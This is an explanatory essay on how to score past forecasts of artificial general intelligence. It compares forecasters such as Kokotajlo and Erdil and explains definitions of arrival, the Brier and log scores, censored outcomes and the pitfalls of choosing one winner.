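# Scoring past forecasts of artificial general intelligence: whom to compare, and over which years

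## What past predictors forecast, and where those forecasts stand now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. People have predicted dates for both since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. According to the catalogue *Timeline of AI timelines*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Later forecasts look more accurate, and as AI improves, people increasingly argue about which forecasters predicted its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against the previous eighteen months and concluded that nearly all of them had expected too little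 progress. Forecasts for those eighteen months can already be checked, but forecasts of AGI are harder to score because it may not have arrived yet.

### Two forecasters and one question

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil make a good first case because they answered the same question at the same time. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), they and Ajeya Cotra each gave a median forecast for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years (about 2027). Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said 13 years (about 2036), and Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, said 40 years (about 2063).

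Kokotajlo's forecast will prove clearly better than Erdil's if those jobs become automatable in 2028, and Erdil's will prove better if it takes until 2060. For dates in between, the answer depends on how the error is measured. Measured in years, the two forecasts are equally wrong if the jobs become automatable in 2045. Measured as a ratio, they are equally wrong if it happens around 2036, because the wait of a little under 13 years would be about three times as long as Kokotajlo forecast and about a third as long as Erdil forecast.

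A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* thought Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024 was somewhat too aggressive, though it was unclear whether he had meant it as his main prediction. The same reviewer found that AI was progressing substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

The two met again three years later. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode of 27 November, described their main disagreement as whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, will give us AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it around 20%. This gap is much narrower than 4 years against 40 suggests, and both men agreed that it wasn't huge.

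Even within one episode, the predicted event differs somewhat, so a score would depend on which statement was graded. In the introduction, Patel said that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In the conversation, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, with a probable acceleration after that.

### The four choices behind a ranking

Any ranking of predictors (the people or groups whose forecasts are being compared) depends on four choices: who is included, which of their statements count, which event they were forecasting, and over which years their forecasts are compared with what happened.

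The choice of reference class, the set of predictors and statements within which a record is judged, can decide much of the result in advance. If AGI arrived in 2036, Kokotajlo and Erdil would score about equally well, but Cotra would score much better than either. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasters, including the forecasting site Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Its compiler picked people who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, and left out most of the famous names in AI because they rarely give specific predictions or revise them. That rule is sensible for studying how careful people change their minds, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether they forecast better than famous people.

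The choice of statements matters most for people who publish often. Kokotajlo's 2023 median was 2027, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario built around that year. In December 2025, the group behind the scenario released the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The following spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November he was back at 2027 for a more demanding milestone. An admirer could accurately quote his 2023 forecast, and a critic could just as accurately quote the one from December 2025.

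Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier. In 2023 he gave a figure of 40 years. By 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, which he described in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) as quite aggressive by most people's standards. By the November 2026 episode, his median for full automation was 2040, more than two decades earlier than his 2023 date. If AGI arrives in 2038, he should surely get some credit for the 2040 figure, but he gave it with three more years of evidence than anybody had in 2023. It is therefore fair to compare it with other forecasts from late 2026, not with Kokotajlo's old one.

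The same person's forecasts can look too fast over one scoring window and too slow over another. The reviewer quoted above thought Kokotajlo's picture of 2024 was too bullish. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post Kokotajlo co-authored, estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the *AI 2027* scenario had placed five months later. These assessments concern different forecasts, so they don't contradict each other, but a scorer who stopped at the end of 2024 would have formed a different impression of Kokotajlo.

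### What would count as arrival

The remaining choice is which event to score, and mistakes here do the most damage because forecasters have used "AGI" and related terms for things that could arrive decades apart.

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of conversation. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a person side by side for five minutes. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, well below Turing's 70%. If the event is passing Turing's test, it happened about twenty-five years after his date.

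The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, uses a strong definition. It asks about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives this wording, but a footnote paraphrases the event as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is stricter. Passing Turing's test by fooling a stranger for five minutes falls far short of either version. A year after a chatbot did that, the panel's typical expert still placed this event around the middle of the century.

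Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has changed between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. Respondents in 2016 forecast when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The new respondents in 2019 forecast an easier milestone, when machines could collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older survey, quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), used a still easier one, when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

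Forecasts can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two events that most readers would take for one. The way of asking matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had to name the year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than people who had to name the probability for a given year.

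Other forecasters predict when AI will be transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Analysts often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. These effects can come long after the capability, since companies can't adopt a system until it exists, and its use has to spread before the effects show up in statistics. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

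The AI Futures Project defines several stages of AI progress. An Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

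These stages might follow each other in months or in many years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated a similar gap, from when AI can handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when 90% of fields have some AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four and 75% that it is under ten. On those estimates, a forecaster could date the first event exactly and still be ten years off on the second.

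Forecasts of AI catastrophe can refer to several different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things that people mean by "timelines", including when human decisions stop mattering, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. AI becoming able to kill everyone is a different event, because an ability may go unused. It may also come before AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities, in biology for instance, could precede general intelligence on any definition. And an AI able to kill everyone might not be able to survive doing so. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population with no humans left. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Anyone comparing Cotra with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known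 person warning of extinction, first has to decide which of these events the comparison is about.

### The forms a forecast takes

Simon's twenty years is a point date, the simplest and least informative kind of forecast, because it doesn't show how sure he was. In a review of early predictions, Open Philanthropy quotes the statistician I. J. Good's guess of 1978 for a machine that would set off an "explosive development in science", at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. Good gave a margin of error for the cost but none for the date. In 1965 he was more careful and called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would come within the century. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this as a prediction for 2000, but Good's wording allows an almost even chance of failure. That makes it much weaker than a point date, so it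 should lose less in scoring if the machine doesn't arrive on time.

A range is a little better if the forecaster says how much probability it holds, but forecasters often don't. Erdil reported in the 2025 essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought there "might be only 2 to 3 years left" until AI surpassed almost all humans at almost everything. That wording doesn't give a probability.

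Medians and other percentiles give the probability of AGI by a few specific dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that in February 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, using a definition with four conditions. Together, these figures give a central estimate and some of the uncertainty around it.

A full distribution gives a probability for every year, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, allows a forecast to get credit for a near miss. Suppose someone gives a high probability to an event happening by 7 July, and it happens on the 14th. If only the deadline is scored, the forecast does badly, although most people would call it close. To build full distributions, Zhang and colleagues fitted a standard statistical curve, the gamma distribution, to the three numbers each respondent gave. They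 acknowledge that this curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come. Every distribution reconstructed from a date, a range or a bet (an implied distribution) involves some choice of this kind, made by the analyst and not the predictor.

Bets put money behind a belief but give only limited information about a person's forecast. Someone who risks $100 to win $200 on AGI by 2030 presumably thinks the chance is above one in three. The bet doesn't show whether they think it is 35% or 95%, or how likely they think AGI is by any later year.

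Scenarios are the easiest kind of forecast to misread. *AI 2027* tells a single dated story, and many readers took the year in the title as the authors' median. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the co-authors, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that median had moved later by the time of publication. A mode can come well before a median. For example, someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. If AGI arrived in 2030, a title based on the mode would be three years early, even though the forecast's median was exactly right.

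### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Whose forecast | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
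| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI on a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, by majority verdict of the panel | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens by then |

The November forecasts followed a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason for their update. They calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their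 simpler extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and a version of the main model that they filtered to fit METR's estimate gives February 2027. These forecasts rely heavily on one measurement with a wide range, taken at one company. Lifland and colleagues say that they published the post quickly and that it may contain errors.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says that earlier in the year Patel would have expected superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade". That forecast changed partly because of METR, but mostly because of mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, with clear tests of success and many easy gains for anyone persistent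 enough to look.

Mowshowitz did not go as far. He puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He also complains that much of the movement was people catching up with evidence they should have taken in months before. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

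The LEAP figure of 2050 looks very late compared with all this, but only some of the gap is real disagreement. The panel answered in April and May, before the METR report and most of the year's mathematics. The question also asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. But "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates how soon they expect it, because that median assumes the agreement comes before 2100, and the typical expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That point falls midway between the panel's 50% year (2050) and its 75% year (2065), at roughly 2057, though combining medians like this is imprecise.

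Two of the short forecasts, the AI Futures Project's 2027 and Christiano's one in three, also reasonably assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do slow it down, and 2027 passes without the predicted developments, neither forecast will have clearly failed, and scorers will have to argue about whether the slowdown was big enough to excuse the miss.

None of the strong definitions (full automation of remote work, HLMI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, LEAP's version of AGI) has an agreed arrival date. Most also lack an agreed judge, though LEAP has its panel vote. The Superhuman AI Researcher definition depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, and a company may never have to choose. Every ranking of these predictors is therefore provisional, including Kokotajlo against Erdil. An arrival in 2028 would settle that comparison for their 2023 forecasts,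 but with an arrival by 2040, much would depend on whether the scorer measures error in years or in proportions.

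## How to score a forecast of an event that may not have happened yet

Measuring Kokotajlo's and Erdil's errors in years or in proportions uses only each forecast's median. Either measure gives forecasters a reason to state their median honestly, but neither gives them credit for saying how sure they are, and nobody can calculate either until AGI arrives. Scoring the probabilities themselves solves both problems, but it requires some awkward choices.

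### The Brier score and the log score

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. Let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A scorer averages the squared gap over all the questions the forecaster answered. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If a question has several possible outcomes, the scorer adds up the squared gaps for all of them, including the outcomes that didn't happen.

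The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂(probability of the actual outcome)

Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0, for someone who was certain and right. A probability of 50% scores −1, 25% scores −2, and every further halving lowers the score by another point. These points are called bits because the logarithms are in base 2. A forecaster who scores one bit higher than another gave the outcome twice as much probability, two bits higher means four times as much, and three bits higher means eight times. The idea goes back at least to 1952 and I. J. Good, the statistician whose guesses about an ultraintelligent machine appeared above.

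A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect, given their beliefs, by reporting exactly what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report would give them a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) is the standard reference for the general theory.

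Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to the right answer. Suppose you are forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, and you know that the chance is about 17%. Reporting 17% scores 0.72 points on average, but reporting 5% scores 0.80, so you do better by exaggerating. Under the log score, 17% does better on average than either 5% or 30%.

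Reporting the probability you believe minimizes your expected Brier score. If you believe p and report q, your expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

Some people dislike the log score because it gives minus infinity to a forecaster who put 0% on something that then happens. Metaculus avoids this by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within that range, overconfidence is heavily penalized. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the score if the forecaster is right, but lowers it by more than three bits if the forecaster is wrong.

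The log score still suits arrival dates better, because its scores add up over time. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that it is the only score that respects conditional probability. A forecaster's score for "no AGI by 2025" plus the score for "AGI in 2026–2030, given none by 2025" equals the score for "AGI in 2026–2030". Dividing the years into periods therefore doesn't change the total.

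### Scoring "not yet"

Medical studies often end while some patients are still alive. Researchers know that each of these patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer. Statisticians call such data censored, and the arrival date of AGI is censored in the same way until AGI arrives. In 2026, nobody can say whether a forecast of 2045 was right, but we can score what the forecaster said about the years already past.

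*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to score a forecast of an event that may not have happened yet. The scorer combines everything after the cut-off date into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score to the simplified forecast. With the log score, someone who gave a 10% chance of arrival by the cut-off gave 90% to "not yet", and scores log₂(0.9) if the event hasn't happened by then.

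Here is an invented example with three forecasters, each of whom gave these probabilities in 2020.

| Arrival of AGI | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| 2026–2030 | 30% | 6% | 25% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 15% | 72% | 30% |

A expects AGI soon, B expects it late, and C is in between. Their log scores, in bits, depend on what happens.

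| What happens | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2025 | −0.74 | −0.03 | −0.15 | B, C, A |
| Arrival in 2026–2030 | −1.74 | −4.06 | −2.00 | A, C, B |
| Arrival in 2031–2040 | −2.74 | −2.32 | −1.51 | C, B, A |
| No arrival by the end of 2040 | −2.74 | −0.47 | −1.74 | B, C, A |

At the end of 2025, B leads, having given 98% to "not yet", compared with 90% from C and 60% from A. But B's lead over C is only 0.12 bits and could easily disappear. If AGI arrives in the next five years, B drops from first to last and A moves from last to first, even though none of them has changed their forecast. A ranking published at the end of 2025 would be arithmetically correct, but the evidence by then covered the only period on which B had been confident and A had been badly wrong.

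The Brier score mostly gives the same order as the log score, but not always. If AGI arrives in 2031–2040, the Brier scores are 0.59 for C, 1.00 for A and 1.16 for B, so A beats B even though B gave the correct period 20% and A only 15%. B loses because the Brier score also depends on how forecasters spread their probability over the wrong periods, and B put 72% on one of them. MacKay finds this rather unfair, and it is another reason to prefer the log score here.

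Forecasts that differ only after the cut-off get the same censored score, as Jonkers and colleagues point out. A fourth forecaster might agree with C that there was a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2025, but think that if AGI hadn't arrived by then, it never would. The two would have identical scores at the end of 2025, so the record so far gives no reason to trust one over the other about the 2030s.

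Scoring only the questions that already have answers gives a biased result. In a large collection of questions about whether something will happen by 2040, nearly all those answered by 2026 will be ones where it has already happened, because most of the others can't resolve to "no" until the deadline. Forecasters will seem to have given these events too little probability, even if their probabilities were perfect. Lehmann (2025) named this problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. This ideal forecaster appeared too cautious until the last deadline had passed.

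Lehmann also found the bias in real forecasts. Of 2,018 resolved questions on Metaculus, only 35 had deadlines after he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, for a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. With AGI, the same mistake would favor people who expected it early, because their forecasts could be counted as correct before later forecasts could. Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for a probability for each year, so that a scorer can cut off every forecast at the same date.

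Metaculus faces a related problem because it scores forecasters for each day that a prediction stands. A question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve to "yes" on any day but to "no" only at the end. If scoring stopped at the landing, forecasters could game it by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore keeps counting the remaining days, with a score of zero, so that each day's weight is set in advance. The cut-off for scoring AGI forecasts also needs to be set in advance. A scorer who checks the rankings every December and publishes only when a favorite is ahead isn't really using a proper score, even if the formula is a proper one.

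### Starting the window later

A scorer can also move the start of the window. Suppose AGI arrives in 2026–2030, and the scorer judges A, B and C only on the years from 2026. The forecasts were made in 2020, so the scorer renormalizes them by removing the probability each gave to 2020–2025 and scaling up the rest to 100%. A's probability for 2026–2030 rises from 30% to 50% (30/60), C's rises from 25% to about 28% (25/90), and B's 6% hardly changes.

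A's log score is now −1.00 and C's is −1.85, so A leads by 0.85 bits, up from 0.26 over the full window. The extra 0.58 bits are what A had lost to C by the end of 2025 by giving too much probability to an early arrival, a loss the new scores leave out.

Changing the window can also reverse the ranking. If AGI arrives in 2031–2040, B beats A over the full window, with a score of −2.32 against −2.74, but with a window that starts in 2026, A beats B, with −2.00 against −2.29.

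An extreme case shows the problem with renormalizing. Suppose somebody in 2020 gave AGI a 99% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and put the last 1% on 2026–2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, the forecast gets a very poor score of −6.64 over the full window. After renormalizing, the 1% becomes 100%, and the forecast gets a perfect score of 0.

Renormalizing gives a score that is still proper in the technical sense. Statisticians call it the conditional likelihood score, and *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) notes that it is insensitive to the total probability the forecaster gave to the window. That is acceptable if we want to know how good A's forecast for the late 2020s was, assuming AGI had not arrived before then. Renormalizing is also hard to avoid when comparing A with someone who first made a forecast in 2026 and so could not have been wrong about 2025. But renormalizing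 doesn't show who had the better record since 2020.

Gneiting and Raftery warn more generally that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster who answers only easy questions can beat a better one who answers hard ones. For AGI, whether it would arrive in the 1970s was an easy question, at least for someone asked in 1969.

### Turning a bare date into probabilities

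The example so far assumes that forecasters give full sets of probabilities, but most well-known predictors of AGI never did, and many just named a year. Taken literally, such a forecast assigns 100% to that year and zero to every other, so anyone who missed by even one year would score minus infinity. To get a usable score, the scorer has to build an implied distribution around the named year.

One reasonable rule is to treat the waiting time as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The named date becomes the median. The 10% point comes at one third of the named wait, and the 90% point at three times the wait. So if someone in 2000 said that AGI was 30 years away, the rule gives a 10% chance by 2010, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2090. In symbols, if the named wait is m years, the probability of arrival within t years is

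P(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ), with σ = ln 3 / 1.2816 ≈ 0.857

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The lognormal shape has some sensible features. It gives no probability to dates before the forecast, and it makes the uncertainty grow with the wait, since a person who says "five years" is presumably claiming more precision than one who says "fifty".

The factor of three is harder to defend because it is a guess about how uncertain people usually are when they name a year, and some of them surely meant to be more precise. As a check, a scorer can repeat the calculation with a narrower range, from two thirds of the wait to one and a half times the wait, which makes σ about 0.316.

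Suppose someone forecast at the start of 2005 that AGI would arrive in 2029, Ray Kurzweil's well-known date. The wait is 24 years. The 10–90% range runs from 2013 to 2077 under the wide spread and from 2021 to 2041 under the narrow one. If AGI arrives in 2027–2030, between 22 and 26 years after the forecast, the wide spread gives that period about 8% and the narrow one about 21%, a difference of 1.4 bits.

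Those 1.4 bits are more than five times A's lead over C in the invented example, and they come entirely from the scorer's assumption, because the predictor named one year in both cases. Any ranking that includes converted dates should therefore use both spreads. If a predictor leads under only one of them, it is fair to attribute the lead to the scorer's assumption.

The choice of spread matters less before AGI arrives. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the wide spread gives that outcome 54% and the narrow one gives it 61%, a difference of only 0.17 bits. The choice matters much more when a forecast misses by a lot, because a narrow spread assumes the predictor was nearly right. If AGI arrives after 2076, the wide spread gives that outcome 10% and the narrow one gives it roughly 1 chance in 4,000, so the narrow one scores more than eight bits lower.

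Analysts who fit curves to survey answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, face a milder form of this problem because each respondent gives several numbers instead of a single date. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the fitted curves also takes judgment.

Another approach avoids the conversion. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, so its penalty comes out in years. Gneiting and Raftery show that for a bare date, the penalty is the number of years by which the date was wrong. Unlike the log score, this score also gives credit for near misses. Jonkers and colleagues have a version for censored events, under which Herbert Simon's prediction of 1985 would have a penalty of about 41 years by the end of 2026, growing by a year every year until AGI arrives. The drawback is that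 this approach treats everybody who named a date as having been certain of it, which seems harsh on people who were never asked how sure they were.

### Scoring only the dramatic cases

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on crises that happened can be very misleading. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, newspapers featured many economists who had predicted it, but that success alone doesn't show that they were good forecasters.

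Their simulation has three forecasters who predict a number 10,000 times. The first uses all the available information correctly. The second ignores it and always predicts the long-run average. The third, an "extremist", has the same information as the first but adds 2.5 to every prediction, when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over all the cases, their average errors are 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 respectively. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the smallest average error, at 1.16 against 1.35 for the first forecaster.

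The same thing happens with probabilities, even under a proper score. Suppose twenty possible breakthroughs each have a 10% chance, and two of them happen. An enthusiast gave each one 90%, and a careful forecaster correctly gave each one 10%. The enthusiast wins by more than six bits if we score only the two breakthroughs that happened, but if we score all twenty, the enthusiast gets about −60 bits and the careful forecaster about −9.

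This problem affects forecasters as well as scorers. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if people check forecasts only when a crisis happens, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one, because no one will penalize them for a false alarm.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment, and they support this with laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Extreme events are rare, and the people most likely to predict them are those who overreact to whatever signal they have just seen, according to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. This is a claim about averages. Some people who predict a dramatic event have understood something that others missed, but a single success isn't enough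 to distinguish them from people who overreacted.

AI forecasts are very exposed to this problem. When a model does something remarkable, people look for whoever predicted it and seldom check what else that person expected by the same date. If AGI arrives in 2028, people will be much more interested in who said 2028 than in what those forecasters had said about 2015. Counting "not yet" as an outcome removes part of the bias, because every year in which the event doesn't happen then goes into the score. Sorting cases by what the forecaster said, and never by what happened, also helps. For example, it is fair to take every event to which someone gave a probability of 80% or more and count how many occurred. Lerch and colleagues find that sorting by forecast is harmless, while sorting by outcome is not.

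### Picking one winner

Announcing a single winner can spoil the result even if a scorer uses a proper rule and includes every case. Under a proper rule, people who want a good average score do best by forecasting honestly, but someone who wants to come first has different incentives.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead claims, say, 95%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

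An honest forecaster can have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice is certain to lose even though she gave the correct probability.

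People do respond to these incentives. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, explained afterward that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a winner must involve some chance if honesty is to be strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery that gives forecasters with better scores a better chance of winning.

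Luck is enough to cause the problem when there are many entrants, even if nobody cheats. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 honest contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same scores. Among the many who were somewhat worse, a few scored higher because their errors happened to fall in the right direction.

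That result depends on the assumptions. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants were somewhat inaccurate, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though less reliably than you might expect. He also assumed that people make errors independently, but admits that in reality they tend to share them. Still, the mechanism seems very relevant to AGI, where hundreds of people have named dates. If a hundred people each picked a different year from 2001 to 2100, one of them would be exactly right about any arrival this century, and we would learn nothing about that person's judgment.

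It is therefore better to publish everyone's score than to declare a winner, and to consider how far apart the scores are. MacKay won his department's World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010, but he calculated that his lead over second place was about a tenth of what would have been convincing and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

### How much one arrival date can show

AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition, and a single outcome can't separate forecasters by much unless one of them was reckless. The gap between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If sensible people spread their forecasts over several decades, the most confident might give the correct period 40% and the least confident 5%, which is a factor of eight, or three bits. A gap of ten bits would require one forecaster to have given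 the outcome about a thousandth of the probability that another did.

You can convert bits into degrees of trust. Suppose that, before anything happened, you assumed that one of A, B and C had the right probabilities and thought each was equally likely to be the one. If AGI then arrives in 2026–2030, you should put 49% on A, 41% on C and 10% on B. You would trust B much less than before, but you would trust A only slightly more than C.

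If C's probabilities were exactly right, there was a 35% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030, in which case A scores best, and a 30% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2040, in which case B does. C scores best only if AGI arrives in the 2030s, which has a 35% chance, so even a perfect forecaster would lose this comparison about two times in three.

Forecasting tournaments get around this by asking many questions. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by 10 percentage points, on questions that are really toss-ups. Over 100 questions, this person still has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and it takes about 400 questions to bring that down to 2%. The questions also have to be largely independent. One person's dates for AGI, superintelligence and the full automation of labor aren't, because a single mistaken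 belief about the pace of AI progress would make all three wrong in the same direction.

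## Deciding which people and which statements count

Even a good scoring rule is of little use on the wrong forecasts, so somebody has to decide whose forecasts to score. Every predictor belongs to many groups, and the same person can look excellent or poor depending on the comparison group. This problem is much older than AI, and philosophers call it the reference class problem.

### One case, many classes

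In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn observed that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, is to live to sixty-one. The insurer could look up how many Englishmen of fifty live that long, or how many people with tuberculosis do. The two frequencies would be far apart, and nothing about John Smith shows which is his true chance.

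In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule works for an insurer with thousands of records, but narrower classes contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only John Smith. The rule also doesn't help someone who has figures for Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients but none for Englishmen with tuberculosis.

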